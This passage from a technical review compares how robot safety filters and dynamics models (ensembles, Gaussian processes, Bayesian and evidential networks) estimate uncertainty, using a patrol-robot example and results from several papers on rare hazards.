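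The filters were compared on a simulated arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The training data included 1,286 failures and 1,714 safe runs. Under ordinary conditions, the filter based on observed error had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. Changing the model's time step or delaying its images then created a mismatch. UNISafe had the fewest failures under these conditions, but it often left the task unfinished because it kept classifying states as unfamiliar, which stalled the arm. The filter based on observed error had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe or ACoFi.

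The hardware test revealed more about what each signal detects. A robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and a throw failed if the tomato landed outside. The training data contained 350 successes and 150 failures. The researchers replayed successful and failed throws with four filters under three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. Under ordinary conditions, all four filters prevented many of the failures.

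When a sudden jerk threw the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the observed-error filter still rescued many throws, while LatentSafe and ACoFi mostly did not. The jerk was an unfamiliar action, which can raise disagreement. In the third condition, the images reached the model ten steps (about two thirds of a second) late. Each image looked ordinary, and UNISafe's score stayed below its threshold in the run that the researchers examined. The observed-error filter rescued twice as many throws as the next best filter, but each condition had only 20 failed throws to rescue, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

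An alarm based on observed error can protect a robot only if the robot can survive the first large error. In the slippery zone, the car could survive it because the error appeared when the car sped up, before it reached the obstacle. At the terrace edge, the first large error is the fall, so the alarm would come too late.

### Filters that stay where the members agree

Two 2026 filters for state-based models are designed to act before any error occurs. They keep the robot within a *certain set*, which contains the states and actions for which the ensemble's uncertainty is low enough, and enlarge that set as data come in.

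*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper et al., 2026) presents UPSi. At each step, UPSi looks for a plan whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed action. Every state the robot might reach under the plan must respect the safety limits, every step must stay in the certain set, and the plan must end somewhere the robot can remain safe.

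UPSi measures certainty by Infoprop's ratio K, the share of the total variance that comes from noise, averaged over the state variables. K is 1 on the wet slope and 1/(1 + 8) = 0.11 on the jetty. If the members had treated a skid as noise with a variance of 100, the same disagreement on the jetty would give a K of 100/(100 + 8) = 0.93, which might count as certain. As a second defence, UPSi uses the predicted noise to calculate which states the robot could reach. A variance of 100 would make that range very wide, so the plan's predicted states could still break a safety limit.

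A theorem shows that UPSi's predicted range contains every state the robot could reach. Like Infoprop, the theorem assumes that the model has negligible bias and does not underestimate noise within the certain set. It also assumes bounded noise and smooth dynamics. The full method needs a controller that is already safe near the starting point, and it assumes that more data never make the model worse. The terrace edge violates the smoothness assumption because the drop is abrupt, and the bias assumption because the ensemble members agree on a biased prediction. UPSi could therefore classify the step over the edge as certain.

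Frauenknecht and colleagues checked the theorem on a cart that balances a pole. All the states reached in 100,000 simulated runs fell within the predicted range. For this check, they assumed that the model was inside its certain set and that they knew the constants describing the system's noise and smoothness. Engineers often don't know those constants, so in the main experiments they used a simpler calculation without the formal guarantee.

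Those experiments used a pendulum, the cart and pole, and a drone. UPSi broke fewer safety limits during training than XMPSC, an earlier filter that uses the same kind of ensemble but doesn't limit disagreement. It also earned about as much reward as MBPO. Its safety advantage over XMPSC was larger on the cart and the drone than on the pendulum. UPSi also calculates reachable states differently from XMPSC, so the comparison suggests that limiting disagreement helps but does not isolate its effect.

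Dyna-SAuR, the method in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, trains its safety filter by reinforcement learning inside the dynamics model. The filter receives a reward of 1 for each imagined step that is both safe and certain. An uncertain step ends the rollout with the same penalty as an actual failure, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount applied to future rewards. This penalty is as large as the total discounted reward for staying safe and certain forever. Dyna-SAuR retrains the model after each round of real experience, and the filter can then usually allow more actions.

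The researchers tested Dyna-SAuR on a cart that had to carry its pole to a goal near the physical limits, and on a two-legged walker with 17 state variables. During training, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than each of three other learning methods. On the cart task, no training run had more than one failure, even though the goal was far from the initial data. The walker's performance soon stopped improving, apparently because the certain set grew too slowly in so many dimensions.

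The hundredfold reduction can't be attributed to disagreement alone. Of the three other methods, two learn about failures largely by experiencing them in the environment, and one has no safety mechanism. The ablation tests, in which the researchers removed parts of Dyna-SAuR, varied the filter's design but kept the certainty requirement, so they don't measure how much disagreement contributed.

In both studies, the engineers defined the dangerous states in advance, so the filters did not have to discover them. The filters needed accurate predictions of when the machine would reach those states, and they used disagreement to avoid relying on poor predictions. According to the Dyna-SAuR paper, safety carries over to the real environment only to the extent that the model is accurate throughout the certain set.

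### Using disagreement to find the hazard first

*Mind the Uncertainty* takes the opposite approach and gives its planner a bonus for disagreement. In the maze with three bridges over lava, a PETS planner found one route and stopped exploring. With the bonus, the agent explored much more of the maze, and the model could learn about the gusts on the shortest bridge.

The researchers then tested two planners with the same well-trained model, over 50 runs each. The planner that used only average predicted cost reached the goal in 58% of runs. Adding a penalty for predicted noise kept the agent off the dangerous bridge and raised the success rate to as much as 96%, although a very large penalty made the agent move only slowly. The gusts were well represented in the training data, which disagreement had helped to collect, so this case resembles that of the robot with 100 recorded falls.

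In another task, random gripper noise made a simulated arm likely to drop a box in one part of its workspace. With the noise penalty, the arm slid the box along the table there and lifted it only where the gripper was reliable. It dropped the box in fewer than 20% of runs, even with considerable noise. The planner used the true simulator instead of a learned model, so this test shows that the penalty helps when the noise estimates are correct, but not whether an ensemble would learn correct estimates.

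A bonus for disagreement also sends the agent into danger while it learns. Falling into lava is harmless in a simulation, but a real patrol robot that explored the edge of a fountain this way could fall in and be damaged.

### The cost of refusing safe actions

A filter that refuses every action prevents every accident the robot could cause by moving, but it also blocks every safe action. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) explains why even a well-designed filter may have to refuse many safe actions. If an encoder gives a safe situation and a dangerous one the same latent state, a filter that uses only that state and the action must make the same decision in both. To block an action in the dangerous situation, it must also block that action in the safe one.

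To measure the problem, Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. They prove that a filter with one decision per cell must reject at least this share of safe transitions to reject every recorded hazard. Suppose the patrol robot's encoder discards information about dew on the top step. If 1,000 of the 10,000 safe transitions in its log are turns at that step, and the same cell contains a few falls, the overlap is 10%. To block those falls, the filter would also have to block the turn on dry nights.

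In a visual navigation task, researchers compared using safety labels to train a classifier on an existing world model, the world model itself, or a separate encoder. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap. Its better information about the hazard let its filter refuse the fewest safe actions, and the robot reach the most goals, under the same limit on missed hazards.

UNISafe uses conformal prediction to set its threshold from ordinary runs, which controls false alarms. Mootz and colleagues instead set theirs from held-out hazards, which keeps the probability of accepting a new hazard below a chosen level δ. This requires at least 1/δ − 1 recorded hazards, or 99 for a 1% miss rate. If one transition in 10,000 is hazardous, collecting 99 would take about a million transitions. The guarantee would also cover only new hazards that resemble the recorded ones.

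## Bayesian and evidential alternatives to ensembles

Recording 99 hazards, as that guarantee requires, would be slow and dangerous with a real patrol robot. Other ways to estimate what a model does not know might warn before the first accident or learn more from the few on record. Two questions apply to each method: whether it warns of a hazard before the log contains any examples, and whether it distinguishes the hazard from harmless randomness once the log does.

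Resampled ensembles did badly at the turn at the top of the steps, both before and after the log contained falls. With no falls in the log, the members' predictions agreed that the turn was safe. After 100 falls, they agreed on a bell curve that gave a serious fall almost no probability.

### Gaussian processes

A *Gaussian process* predicts the outcome at a new input by comparing that input with the transitions in the log. The comparison uses a *kernel*, a function that specifies how similar the outcomes at two inputs should be. For inputs a distance d apart, a common choice is

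k(d) = s² exp(−d² / 2ℓ²).

Here s is the model's standard deviation before it has any data, and the *length scale* ℓ sets how far the influence of each data point reaches. After one exact observation at distance d, the remaining standard deviation is

s √(1 − exp(−d² / ℓ²)).

With a length scale of 1 metre, this rises from zero at the observation to 99% of s two metres away. On the wooden jetty, far from any data, the model would therefore be about as uncertain as if it had no data. A Gaussian process with a fixed kernel of this type cannot become confident in an unvisited region, which is an advantage over ensembles, whose members can agree there by accident. This is consistent with the road-traffic test by Vieira and colleagues, in which a Gaussian process was sensibly uncertain away from the measurements and the ensemble mostly was not.

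The terrace edge is harder because this kernel assumes that outcomes change smoothly. Heights on the terrace vary by only 10 cm, so suppose s is 5 cm and the length scale is again 1 metre. Half a metre past the last data point, the standard deviation is at most 2.4 cm, and the other measurements on the terrace reduce it further. The true error is about 150 cm, more than 60 times as large. Engineers who know that terraces can end in drops could set s to 150 cm, which would raise this maximum to about 70 cm. The model would then give a warning at the edge, but it would give the same one half a metre beyond the data on flat paving.

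Smoothness also causes trouble after the robot has recorded a hazard. At the three loose bricks, a skid of 10 units lies next to firm paving with no skid. A length scale of 1 metre would blur the two together. A length scale of 10 cm could separate them, but predictions would then be uncertain for all paving more than about 10 cm from a logged point. Covering a 10-by-10-metre terrace at that spacing takes about 10,000 points for position alone, before the robot varies its heading or speed. The same problem arises wherever a robot touches something, because forces change abruptly on contact. Some kernels let the length scale vary from place to place, but the software needs data near the edge to learn where to shorten it.

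The computation this method needs grows with the cube of the number of transitions, as Huang, Cui and colleagues (2023) note in *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Going from 10,000 transitions to the 840,000 in the robot-arm log that Seitzer and colleagues used would multiply the computation by about 600,000. Engineers can reduce it by summarising the log with fewer points, but they lose some accuracy.

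An unseen outcome at a familiar place escapes a Gaussian process for a simple reason. If the robot has made the same turn n times, and the recorded drops have a noise variance of σ², the variance of the predicted mean is

1 / (1/s² + n/σ²).

With s = 1, σ² = 0.01 and 100 tries, the standard deviation is 0.01, the same as the ensemble's spread with no falls. The formula depends on the number of tries but not their outcomes, so as long as the kernel and noise level stay fixed, the standard deviation is 0.01 whether the log contains no falls, one fall or 50. The first recorded fall, by contrast, made the ensemble's disagreement ten times larger.

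The software can re-estimate the noise level after a fall, but Huang and colleagues point out that Gaussian process dynamics models usually assume the same noise everywhere. Suppose the log has 10,000 transitions from all over the site, with an ordinary noise variance of 0.01. A single 10-unit fall adds 100/10,000 = 0.01 to the average squared error, so the estimated noise roughly doubles across the whole site, and the turn at the top of the steps would look no more dangerous than anywhere else.

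### Distributions over network weights

A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting. Training starts with a *prior*, the distribution before any data, and uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards weights that make the log more probable, which gives the *posterior*. To predict, the software draws several sets of weights from the posterior and compares their predictions, much as it would with ensemble members.

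In principle, this can warn of a hazard that never appears in the log. Suppose the prior gives a 10% probability that the turn causes a fall one time in 100, and a 90% probability that it never does. A hazardous turn would still produce 100 safe tries in a row 37% of the time, so after 100 safe tries, Bayes' rule lowers the 10% only to 3.9%. The predicted probability of a fall would then be about 1 in 2,600, and a planner with a severe penalty for falls could respond to that. An alarm that used only the epistemic term could still miss the hazard, because the standard deviation of the mean drop would be about 0.02, not far above the 0.01 for a harmless turn.

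The warning comes entirely from the prior. In practice, Bayesian neural networks usually have a bell-shaped prior on each weight, which encodes no information about wheels or steps. Calculating the posterior exactly is also impractical for all but small networks, so engineers approximate it, and the approximation can discard the possibilities that matter.

*Dropout* switches off a random selection of a network's units for each prediction and measures how much the predictions vary. Huang and colleagues warn that this variation depends heavily on the dropout rate and the size of the network. Suppose a prediction of 10 is the sum of 100 equal contributions, and those that remain after dropout are scaled up to keep the average at 10. If each contribution independently has a 10% chance of being switched off, the standard deviation is 0.33, and if the chance is 50%, it is 1.0. This calculation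 doesn't use the number of transitions in the log, so more data can reduce the spread only by changing the network's weights.

Huang and colleagues' method, DPETS, combines dropout with an ensemble and restricts dropout's random selections to a fixed set in each episode to make the uncertainty more stable. On several simulated tasks and a robot arm, DPETS earned more reward than related model-based methods. It also filters predicted noise out of its rollouts so that the uncertainty does not grow too quickly over many steps. This filtering could work badly for the turn at the top of the steps, because once the ensemble members have learned the 100 falls as noise, the filter would remove most traces of them from the plan.

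A *Laplace approximation* trains one network normally and then measures how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from their final values. The less a weight affects the loss, the wider the distribution it gets. Networks sampled from these distributions are all close to the trained one, so if the trained network models a skid as noise, most of the sampled networks will probably do the same.

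*Variational* methods choose a simple family of distributions, often an independent bell curve for each weight, and search it for the member closest to the posterior. How they measure closeness affects the result and matters a great deal for warnings.

### A random input for outcomes with two peaks

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2016), in *Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Bayesian Neural Networks*, gave a Bayesian network an extra random input z:

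next state = f(state, action, z; W) + ε.

W stands for the weights, and ε is normally distributed noise. For each prediction, the software draws z from a normal distribution. At the top of the steps, the network could learn to predict a 10-unit fall whenever z is more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean, and no fall otherwise. Since z exceeds that threshold in 1% of draws, the model would then predict a serious fall with the correct probability.

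In their 2018 paper, Depeweg and colleagues separated the uncertainty that comes from W from the uncertainty that comes from z and ε. With H for entropy, the epistemic part is

H(next state) − average over W of H(next state, given W).

This has the same form as UNISafe's score, with sampled weights in place of ensemble members. After 100 recorded falls, all plausible weights should give the same 1% probability of a fall, so the epistemic part would be small. The hazard would still appear in the shape of the predicted distribution, where a planner that drew enough samples could find it. If the log contained no falls at that turn, there would be none for z to account for, and the model would have no more basis than an ensemble for predicting one.

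The estimate takes a lot of computation. In the experiments on choosing new data, the researchers used 500 samples of the weights and 500 of z, which gives 250,000 predictions for one input if the software pairs every weight sample with every z sample. A PETS ensemble makes five predictions for the same input.

They first checked the method on two small problems with 750 data points each. In one, the noise varied with the input. The epistemic part of the uncertainty was high where data were scarce, but the total uncertainty did not identify those regions. In the other, the outcome followed either of two curves with equal probability. The model learned both curves, and its epistemic uncertainty rose towards the end of the range with few data points.

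### The canoe and the waterfall

The wet-chicken task is a canoe trip on a river 5 units wide and 5 long, with a waterfall at the end. The canoeist earns more reward closer to the waterfall, but going over it sends the canoe back to the start. If the canoe is x units from the bank where the current is slowest and y units down the river, its next position along the river is

y + (a − 1) + v + (3.5 − v)τ, with v = 3x/5.

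Here a is the paddling, from −1 (upstream) to 1 (downstream), v is the drift of the current, and τ is the turbulence, a random number between −1 and 1. If the result exceeds 5, the canoe goes over.

The same waterfall is a different kind of hazard in different parts of the river. Consider a canoe at y = 4 with no paddling:

| Position across the river | Next position along the river, before any fall | Chance of going over |
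|---|---|---|
| Slow bank (x = 0) | −0.5 to 6.5 | 21% |
| Middle (x = 2.5) | 2.5 to 6.5 | 37.5% |
| Fast bank (x = 5) | 5.5 to 6.5 | 100% |

In the middle, the canoe ends up either back at the start or between 2.5 and 5 units down the river. At the fast bank, the fall is fully predictable from the canoe's position.

The model that Depeweg and colleagues trained on 7,500 random transitions had the highest epistemic uncertainty beside the abrupt reset, in the corner where the fast bank meets the waterfall. By the rules of the task, a canoe there is certain to go over, so the uncertainty came from the difficulty of learning the reset, not from randomness. Total uncertainty did not show this.

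The result is good evidence that the model can separate the two kinds of uncertainty when a log contains many accidents, but it is not evidence about logs in which accidents are rare. If random exploration had covered the river and the possible actions evenly, about a fifth of the transitions, or roughly 1,500, would have been falls. Coverage was uneven, but falls must still have been common.

After choosing its own new data, the model also outperformed a Gaussian process on the same task, with a log-likelihood of 1.18 against −3.22. Depeweg and colleagues expect that a Gaussian process whose noise varies with the input would match the model on the small problem with varying noise, but not on the two-curve or river problems.

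### The approximation can remove the warning

The measure of closeness used in training has a parameter, α. When α is 1 or higher, the approximate distribution tends to cover the whole posterior. As α approaches 0, the method becomes ordinary variational training, which tends to fit only one region of the posterior.

On the two small problems, the epistemic uncertainty vanished as α approached 0. The model attributed more and more of the variation to z, so it counted epistemic uncertainty as noise. At α = 1, the split between epistemic uncertainty and noise resembled the one from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a much slower sampling method that the researchers treat as the gold standard. The data and the network were the same in each case, so a low estimate of epistemic uncertainty may reflect only the training method.

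Engineers who tune α only for accurate predictions could weaken the warning without noticing. In the 2016 paper, α = 0.5 generally gave the best predictions, but in the 2018 paper it gave a worse split than α = 1.

### Choosing which uncertainty to avoid

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables*, point out that one drastic error at a single transition can make a whole policy useless. Their remedy is to penalise uncertainty about costs while training the policy. The 2018 version minimises

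expected cost + Σₜ √(w_e² × epistemic variance + w_a² × aleatoric variance),

where both variances are those of the cost at step t, and the weights w_e and w_a let engineers decide which kind of risk to avoid.

On an industrial plant simulator, a policy that ignored both epistemic uncertainty and noise did much worse than the model had predicted. Penalising only epistemic uncertainty gave the best balance between low cost and accurate cost predictions, and adding a noise penalty made the results worse. A penalty based on distance from the logged data also worked, but less well. On a wind-turbine simulator, the best policies used a noise penalty, probably because turbulence strongly affects average cost there.

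The epistemic term estimates the model's error only if the true weights are a typical draw from the approximate posterior, which they are not for an unseen fall. The researchers also measured success by average costs at each step, which an accident in one run out of 10,000 would hardly change.

### Evidential regression

Ensembles and Bayesian networks need several predictions for every step. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, proposed a single network that estimates both kinds of uncertainty in one pass. For each variable it outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, which define a *normal-inverse-gamma* distribution over the unknown mean μ and noise variance σ². (This α has nothing to do with the training setting above.) The prediction and the two uncertainties are

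prediction = γ

aleatoric: E[σ²] = β / (α − 1)

epistemic: Var[μ] = β / (ν(α − 1)).

ν is usually interpreted as the number of *virtual observations* from which the mean was estimated. For the wet slope, where the robot's sideways drift has a mean of 4 cm and a noise variance of 9, the network might output γ = 4, ν = 900, α = 2 and β = 9. The aleatoric variance is then 9 and the epistemic variance is 9/900 = 0.01. For the unvisited jetty, it might output γ = 4, ν = 0.125, α = 2 and β = 1, which gives an aleatoric variance of 1 and an epistemic variance of 8. These values nearly match those in the earlier ensemble example, but they come from one network.

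The training loss has two parts. One is the negative log-likelihood of the observed outcome under a Student's t distribution, which is what remains after averaging over all possible means and variances. The other is a penalty,

λ |y − γ| (2ν + α),

which lowers the claimed evidence when the prediction is wrong. With λ = 0, the network becomes overconfident.

A Student's t distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian, which helps a little after a fall. With α close to its minimum of 1 and a scale of 0.1, it gives a drop of more than 5 units a probability of about 1 in 5,000. That is about 400 times the Gaussian's 5 in 10 million, but still 50 times too low. It also gives the same probability to the robot rising by more than 5 units.

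### Why the evidence need not count data

Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, found that the likelihood cannot determine all four outputs. It depends on β and ν only through the combination β(1 + ν)/ν. With α = 2, all three rows below predict exactly the same distribution of outcomes, so they fit any log equally well:

| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total |
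|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.0198 | 0.0198 | 1.98 | 2 |

The likelihood can determine how much total uncertainty the network should predict, but not how much of it comes from ignorance. The penalty then pushes ν down wherever there is any error, which favours the bottom row. Neither part of the loss makes ν grow with the amount of data, because a hundred identical turns multiply both parts by 100 and leave the best value of ν unchanged.

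Meinert and colleagues then asked why the method often gives sensible results anyway. They trained 50 networks on 1,000 noisy points from the curve y = x³. Large errors push ν down faster, so its final value depended mostly on how wrong the network had been at each point early in training, and in effect measured how quickly the network had learned each part of the curve. As Amini and colleagues had found, the networks predicted high epistemic uncertainty outside the range of the data. But their predicted noise peaked at a standard deviation of about 0.7, when the true value was 3 everywhere.

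One of their tests resembles the case of the loose bricks. The outcome was 1 in a very narrow strip and 0 elsewhere, with much more noise to the right of the strip's centre than to the left. If the 1,000 training points were spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about five fell in the strip. The network fitted the strip badly and raised its predicted noise there, as often happens with likelihood training. However, the errors in the strip also lower ν, so the epistemic term can rise at a hard transition that every member of an ensemble has modelled as noise.

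The same mechanism makes the term respond to real noise. In the strip test, part of the noise on the right was counted as epistemic uncertainty. Meinert and colleagues reduced this effect by dividing each error by the predicted width of the distribution. With the original loss, both a patch of harmless gravel and a turn with 100 recorded falls could raise the "epistemic" score. That would at least keep an alarm on at the top of the steps, but the engineers could not tell from the score which of the two places was dangerous.

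### Can any loss reward honest ignorance?

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) argue in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* that no loss seems to fix this problem, for either regression or classification.

Suitable losses exist for ordinary predictions. Under such a loss, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30% minimises the expected loss by reporting 30%. The difficulty arises when the forecaster must also report how sure that 30% is. In the coin example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, a learner who knows the coin is fair and one who considers every bias equally likely both expect heads half the time. The loss compares each report with a single observed outcome, so both learners expect the same loss from any given report. The same report is therefore best for both, and the loss cannot reward them for describing their different states of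 knowledge.

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, trained ordinary networks on 100 fresh training sets from the same source and compared the variation in their predictions with the spread given by evidential networks. In a simple task with two possible outcomes, the two clearly differed, especially where there were no data. For one common type of loss, repeated training of evidential networks on the same data could also give very different results. The penalty in such methods mostly sets an "uncertainty budget" for the whole training set, so the amount of uncertainty depends on the λ that engineers choose. They report that a regression experiment agreed with the theory.

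Their theorem shows only that some values of λ give the wrong answer, so a carefully chosen λ might still give the right one. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) rules this out for a class of classification methods by deriving the best possible output and showing that it differs from the target for every λ.

The target of Jürgens and colleagues also shows a limit of ensembles. Fresh logs of 100 tries at the turn at the top of the steps would contain different numbers of falls, so the mean drop would vary between logs, with a standard deviation of 0.1. An ensemble resampled from one log without falls has a spread of 0.01, a tenth of what it should be. The ideal score would therefore signal the hazard before this robot's first fall, but calculating it requires fresh logs from the true process, some of which contain falls.

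### What defenders of evidential methods say

Several researchers accept the mathematics but dispute how much it matters. Jürgens and colleagues themselves note that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only a good ranking of inputs by uncertainty, which may explain why evidential methods often do well at it. Meinert and colleagues similarly concede that the exact value matters less if a robot hands over to a person whenever uncertainty is high, and that a heuristic that takes little compute and needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs is "still highly valuable". *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates how relevant search results are to users, takes this view in practice. It adds a term that rewards spread-out predictions, and it stops training early, before the predicted distribution can collapse to a single point.

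Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) offer a more ambitious defence in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*. They interpret the evidence in classification as *pseudo-counts*, imaginary observations that update a prior as real ones would, with a factor that controls how much each one counts. This gives the evidence a clear meaning, though not as a count of real data, and explains what many variants of the method have in common. But the network in this account has a single setting of its weights, so the method leaves out uncertainty about them. Liu and colleagues also accept the criticism that the method's uncertainty need not fall to zero even with unlimited data.

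Other work tries to fix how evidential networks are trained. When predicted uncertainty is very high, the gradients can fall to zero, and the network stops learning from those points. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) adds a penalty to keep the network learning from them.

For a patrol robot, the defence based on ranking is reasonable on the jetty, where a high score could make the robot stop and call for help. It is weaker at a familiar turn where a fall is possible but absent from the training data. Training errors there are small, so nothing lowers the evidence, and the turn would rank among the safest places on the route.

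### Comparisons of accuracy, calibration and cost

Amini and colleagues compared their evidential networks with dropout and with ensembles of five networks on nine standard regression datasets. Evidential networks had the best negative log-likelihood, or statistically tied for it, on all nine. Their average errors were similar to those of the other methods. They took about 0.8 to 1.2 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 3.3 to 3.8 for the ensemble, even though the ensemble's members ran in parallel.

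These likelihoods do not show that the method separates the two uncertainties correctly, since every row in the table of evidential outputs above has the same likelihood. Meinert and colleagues repeated another of the original tests, which estimates distances from a single photograph, and found that the epistemic score was almost identical to the width of the predicted distribution, which normally represents noise. With longer training, an ordinary network with one predicted variance also got better at separating familiar from unfamiliar photographs, while its calibration got worse. A method can therefore be good at detecting unfamiliar inputs and still be poorly calibrated.

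Depeweg and colleagues (2016) compared dynamics models directly. On the river task, they trained each model on 2,500 transitions and then trained a policy inside it. The "plain network" has neither a distribution over weights nor a random input.

| Model | Squared error (lower is better) | Log-likelihood (higher is better) | Policy reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.289 | −1.755 | −2.71 |
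| Bayesian network, variational | 1.347 | −1.140 | −2.67 |
| Bayesian network, α = 0.5 | 1.347 | −1.057 | −2.37 |
| Bayesian network, α = 1 | 1.359 | −1.070 | −2.42 |
| Gaussian process | 1.359 | −1.722 | −3.05 |

The plain network had the lowest squared error but the worst likelihood. Predicting the average outcome minimizes squared error, but near the waterfall the canoe may never end up at the average position. Policies improved when the model represented both outcomes, and the best policy's reward came close to −2.34, which a planner achieved and which served as an upper bound.

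The pattern was similar on gas turbine data, where the plain network again had the lowest error, but the Bayesian network with α = 0.5 had the best likelihood and policy. On the industrial simulator, the Gaussian process did far worse than the rest, with a reward of −285 compared with −171 for the best Bayesian network. The researchers suspect that its uncertainty grew too large over the 75 steps of each plan, which would mean that too much uncertainty can ruin a plan as well as too little.

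The comparison did not include an ensemble, but the small test in *Bayes-Adaptive Deep Model-Based Policy Optimisation* did. In a gap in the data, samples from a Bayesian network still differed where the ensemble members' predictions had nearly converged. This result favours Bayesian networks in unvisited regions, but it comes from a toy problem.

Neither the nine regression datasets nor the river task isolates rare hazards. A canoeist who goes over the waterfall loses only the reward missed while drifting back down the river, so the policy scores do not show how often each policy went over. A model could also have a good average log-likelihood while assigning almost no probability to a one-in-10,000 accident. If it assigned that accident a probability of 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 10,000, its average log-likelihood would fall by only about 0.0007, far less than the differences between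 runs of the same method.
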